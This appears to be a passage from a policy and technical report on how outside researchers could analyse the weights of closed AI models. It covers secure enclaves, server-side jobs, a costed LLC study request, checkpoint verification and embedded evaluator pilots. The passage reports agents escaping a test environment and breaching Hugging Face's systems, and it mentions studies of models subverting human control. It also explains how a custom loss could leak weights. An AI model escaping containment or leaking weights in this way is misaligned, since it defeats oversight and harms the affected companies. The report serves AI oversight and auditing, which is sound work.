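A researcher who works on the developer's premises can, in principle, run every method and follow up unexpected results immediately. Copying the weights by photographing a screen would be impractical, because at 5,000 numbers per photograph, a 32-billion-parameter model would take 6.4 million photographs. The greater security risks are network connections, storage devices and what people remember. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another, and suggest safeguards used in other industries, such as escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file someone opens. The developer would normally pay for the computing, since the work runs on its GPUs.

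A secured remote environment offers similar freedom without the travel. The researcher connects to a server that blocks downloads. A stricter version uses a secure enclave, hardware that hides a computation from whoever operates the machine. An enclave can also sign a record of the code and weight file it loaded. For a closed model, this record is the best evidence any of these arrangements offers of which model was used. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they work reliably on large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

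With server-side jobs, the researcher writes the program, and the developer runs it and returns only the results they agreed on. This suits the LLC better than parameter decomposition, whose full results would reveal the weights. Either side can pay for the run. The researcher has to trust the developer to load the right checkpoint and run the program unchanged.

A training API lets customers make model organisms at their own expense. Misuse is a bigger danger than theft, because a customer could train the model to do something harmful. Customers can test how the resulting model behaves, but they can't verify which base model the service trained.

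Some training services might also accept a custom loss. That would be enough to estimate the LLC if the loss could refer to the weights. Take plain gradient descent with a step of $\eta/2$ on

$$n\beta\, L_B(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{\eta}}\;\xi_t\cdot(w-w^*)$$

The gradient of the loss function's last term supplies the random noise, so each update is exactly an SGLD step. But a customer who can define the loss could also set it equal to a single weight and read that weight from the reported value, so the API would no longer keep the weights private. To prevent this, the provider would have to approve each loss function, which would make the arrangement a server-side job. A service that trains only LoRA adapters would also limit the SGLD chain to low-rank changes.

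Finally, the developer's own staff can run any of these methods, at the developer's expense and with the least risk of a leak. An outsider then has to trust the developer's choice of model, method and results. A formal attestation helps a little because it commits the company to a specific claim. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave one to the evaluation organisation METR, stating that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

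The table shows what each arrangement allows if the developer cooperates.

| Arrangement | QK and OV tables | Parameter decomposition | LLC | Checkpoint comparison | Training an organism | Subtracting its original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public weights, checkpoints and data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, even from an early checkpoint | Yes |
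| Copy under contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the contract covers checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer kept checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Secured remote environment | Yes | With enough GPUs | With enough GPUs | If the server holds checkpoints | With enough GPUs | Yes |
| Server-side jobs | Summaries only | Importances and edits, not the parts | Yes | Yes, for agreed measures | Yes, as a hosted model | Summaries only |
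| Training API | No | No | Only with custom losses | No | Yes | Only with the adapter file |
| Developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer kept checkpoints | Yes | Yes |

### Checking which model the developer analysed

The developer can start by publishing the hash of a weight file before the study, and the job can record the hash of the file it loads. If the hashes match, the file wasn't switched after publication, but it still may not be the model customers use.

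To check that a job uses the same model as the public service, the researcher can run a few hundred fixed prompts through both and compare the answers. If two versions of a model choose the same next token on 97% of prompts, the chance that they agree on all of 200 prompts is only 0.2%. Identical weights can also give different answers on different hardware, so the researcher should first measure how often the service gives different answers to the same prompt. System prompts, safety filters and lower numerical precision can also cause mismatches.

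Even a good match on outputs might not rule out deception. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers, a probe given only a model's prediction did no better than chance at detecting that the developer had returned the response to a different input. Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory show that a particular computation ran on a particular file without revealing the file, but they have the same efficiency problem as enclaves.

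Evaluators can also get an out-of-date model. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the version evaluators tested is no longer close to the one customers get. A study should therefore name the checkpoint it covers and make no claim about later ones.

### A request for a local learning coefficient study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the estimated LLC of a closed 32-billion-parameter model follows a slow trend through pretraining, and whether post-training breaks that trend. The request below uses the chain lengths and batch sizes that Urdshals and colleagues used on Pythia, and its other figures are illustrative.

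| Part of the request | Terms |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 14 from pretraining and six from post-training, each with its training step and hash |
| Text | 12,800 public texts of 2,048 tokens, supplied by the researcher |
| Sampler | The RMSProp version of SGLD, with four chains of 100 steps and 32 texts per step |
| Trial runs | 30, covering five step sizes and three inverse temperatures at two checkpoints |
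| Main runs | One estimate for each of the 20 checkpoints, all at the same settings |
| Model evaluations | 20,000 forward and backward passes on batches of 32 texts, and about 33,000 forward passes on single texts |
| Computing | About 800 GPU-hours, or $1,600, paid by the researcher |
| Permitted outputs | For each estimate, 400 rises in loss, four distances moved, four KL divergences and the estimate itself |
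| Forbidden outputs | Weights, gradients, activations and random seeds |

In Ji and colleagues' tests, the chains fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples. Using new texts in every batch prevents this. An estimate uses 400 batches of 32 texts, so it needs 12,800 texts.

The evaluation count comes from the 50 estimates, each with 400 steps. The job uses the extra forward passes to measure each checkpoint's starting loss on 1,024 texts and to compare the altered model's predictions with the original's on 64 texts at the end of each of the 200 chains. These passes add less than 2% to the computing.

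The job returns only the increases in loss, which are enough for the estimate. Returning absolute losses at 20 checkpoints would show competitors how quickly the developer's training improves the model.

The developer's engineers review the code before running anything. The researcher can make the review easier by submitting one short program that makes no network connections, reads only the listed files and passes every output through a single function. The engineers choose the random seeds and keep them secret.

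The outputs are 20,450 numbers of four bytes each, or 82 kilobytes, about one part in 780,000 of the weight file. The program can't output more than this, so even a malicious one couldn't steal the model in one job. It could still steal a small secret, since 82 kilobytes can hold a document of 13,000 words. The reviewers therefore have to confirm that the program computes losses and doesn't hide other data in their digits. If two weeks of an engineer's time cost $8,000, the review would cost five times as much as the GPUs.

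The developer and the researcher should each first run the same program on four checkpoints of a public model, Pythia-6.9B, which takes about 14 GPU-hours and costs $28 per party. They can share the random seeds for this test because the weights are public. The two sets of losses should start out almost identical, and the estimates should agree to within the spread between chains. A small deep linear network, whose exact LLC is known, is a useful second test.

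The request should also state when the study will stop. If the Pythia chains drift far from the trained weights, there is no point in running the program on the closed model. If the closed model's chains drift, the researcher shouldn't report the result as the model's LLC.

Two more terms would protect the researcher. One reserves 80 GPU-hours, enough for five more estimates, for following up on unexpected results. The other lets the researcher say publicly which outputs the developer withheld.

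### What the access levels require

Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated researchers' access needs in 2023, when much of the discussion was about what an API could offer. Charnock and colleagues turned this kind of work into three access levels in January 2026. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| Level | Model access it adds | Weight-based work it allows |
|---|---|---|
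| AL1 | Queries to the model, its checkpoints and versions without safety training | Checkpoint studies that use only outputs |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on custom data, log-probabilities and sampling settings | Making model organisms |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning with a custom loss | Potentially nearly everything, depending on the hooks and permitted losses |

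AL3 is described as white-box access, but the operations listed for it don't include reading weight matrices or running the model at weights the evaluator chooses. An evaluator could therefore have AL3 access and still be unable to request an OV circuit. But if the hooks covered every linear layer, the evaluator could recover the weight matrices, so a developer can't tell from the label alone how much it would reveal. A request for access should list specific operations rather than name a level.

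Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators hadn't yet piloted white-box access on closed models. They considered AL2 clearly within companies' reach and AL3 more experimental. They found that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. The LLC request above would take about 100 hours on eight GPUs, which would fit into 20 business days. The code review and the Pythia test would take up much of the remaining time.

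Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match their three access levels to these terms. On their reading, a signatory has to offer at least AL1, and 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Under the Code, companies should also share training data and past test results where the risk and the method call for it. Charnock and colleagues admit that the Code is open to interpretation, but nothing in their account suggests that it obliges a company to let outsiders analyse its weights.

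*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale, which measures how much confidence an audit justifies. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that can rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

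Depth of access and level of assurance both matter for a weight-based study. Estimating the LLC through a server-side job involves deep access to the model, but the result provides little assurance if the outside researcher can't confirm which checkpoint the developer loaded. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material on-site with only part of an audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Under this arrangement, one member of a research team could watch the job load the weights and check their hash.

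In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It isn't law, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The evaluators might be able to run weight-based analyses, but this arrangement wouldn't by itself give university researchers access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

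In September 2026, frontier AI companies promised to go further than these proposals by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, as described in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, argues that such access can be more flexible than testing through an external interface and allow stronger security controls. This flexibility matters for weight-based research because an evaluator inside the company can change the analysis after seeing the first result.

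OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. An on-site visit with narrow enough terms can therefore provide less access than an API.

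On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, using a secure environment on its premises. The terms vary:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
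- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access that includes sampling from its checkpoints.
- Goodfire, where some of VPD's developers work, will analyse "model internals".

The last of these is the closest thing to a white-box pilot on a closed model since Charnock and colleagues wrote. "Model internals" could mean activations, weights or both. Either way, the work has a narrower purpose than an audit. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

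NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some safety researchers consider the whole programme too restrictive and far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners.

The disagreement also concerns publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not for a finding to be redacted merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its conclusions, but it can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

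A weight-based study would have the same problem. The evidence for a claim about one attention head might be a table that the developer considers confidential. If the developer redacted it, readers could not check the conclusion. Agreeing on the output format beforehand, as in the LLC request, avoids much of this problem.

### Theft, trade secrets and independence

A developer's best argument against releasing weights is that it can't undo the release. It can grant access later if its restrictions prove too strict, but it can't retrieve a stolen model. Tse and colleagues explain that anyone with the weights can train away a model's safeguards, and that a single modified version can then spread to many users.

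Trade secrets are easier to steal than weights because they are small enough to remember. Someone could learn a model's width or the data mixture that worked best and tell a competitor. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Developers can also fairly ask what they would gain by taking these risks, since no experiment has yet isolated a benefit of weight access in auditing a large model.

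Researchers answer that a fixed menu of analyses would soon be out of date and would let the developer decide which questions they can ask. A menu agreed in January 2026 would have missed VPD, which appeared in May, and sparse weight decomposition and ASPD, which followed in August and September. A menu can also hide a method's faults. For example, a service that returned only LLC estimates would have hidden the drift that Ji and colleagues found.

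The developer also has a stake in the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating the company's preferred ones. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.

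These conditions may not be enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to AI companies and to charities in the effective altruism movement. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor. Such ties are a good reason to let several groups with different funders submit jobs, though they don't show that any result is wrong. Involving several groups is easier with server-side jobs than with desks inside the company, because many groups can use the same system and repeat each other's analyses.

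For a study with a clear measurement, such as the LLC, a server-side job gives both the developer and the researchers most of what they need. The security objection to handing out copies of the weights is strong, but it is much weaker for a reviewed job that returns 82 kilobytes, particularly if the developer limits the total output across all jobs so that nobody can assemble the weights from many small results. Researchers have good reason to object to a menu of ready-made analyses, but less reason to object when they write the program themselves.

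In exploratory work, each result determines the next question. Sending every change through code review could take weeks, and the review would cost far more than the computing. Researchers doing this kind of study need to work at the developer's premises or in a remote environment, with checks only on what leaves it. The developer would have to accept that outsiders will see confidential details, and the outsiders would have to accept that they may not be able to publish all of them.

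### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't get any of these arrangements can study an open-weight model instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the leading open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by about three months on benchmark scores. Tests on open-weight models can therefore show publicly that a method works only on small, outdated models before anyone asks a developer to run it.

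But models with similar scores don't necessarily have similar mechanisms. Even McCann's nine copies of Pythia-70m had differently rotated residual streams. A finding about a particular head or weight matrix in one model has no obvious counterpart in a model with a different architecture and training data.

Chlenski and colleagues provide the best measurements of how well explanations transfer between models. They deleted single words as well as whole sentences. Across all model pairs, the median $r^2$ was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.17 for the effects of deleting a word. Much of the agreement on answers arose because the models got the same questions right. Among questions with the same correct answer, the $r^2$ for answers fell to between 0.41 and 0.50, about the same as for the effects of deleting a sentence.

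They also compared internal measurements between open models and found very similar attention patterns (median $r^2$ of 0.90). But a model's attention to a sentence barely predicted how much deleting that sentence changed another model's answer (median $r^2$ below 0.01). The deletions moved the models' final internal vectors by similar amounts (0.84) but changed the vectors' alignment with the answer in different ways (0.20). A researcher who saw matching attention patterns could easily conclude that two models work the same way even when they rely on different evidence.

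A stand-in model is more reliable on some questions than on others. When Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o, they ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen correctly identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for guessing. In the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the reliable cases.

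Agreement was highest between the most closely related models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, with an $r^2$ of 0.96 for answers and 0.83 for the effects of deletions. A developer that won't release its current model might therefore help researchers by releasing a closely related older one. Models in the same family don't always agree well, though, and the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly even with the larger Qwen models.

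These experiments cover multiple-choice tasks and deletions from the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues say that such deletions may not be suitable for testing claims about circuits, so there is no direct evidence on whether findings about weights carry over from open models to closed ones. Researchers can use open models to develop a method, choose its settings and show that a mechanism can exist, but not to establish that a particular closed model has it.

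A developer could measure the transfer directly by running the same job on its own model and an open one. The LLC request already includes a run on Pythia. Adding a modern open model of similar size, with 20 checkpoints and its own trial runs, would roughly double the computing bill to $3,200. Both sets of results would be small enough to publish in full.
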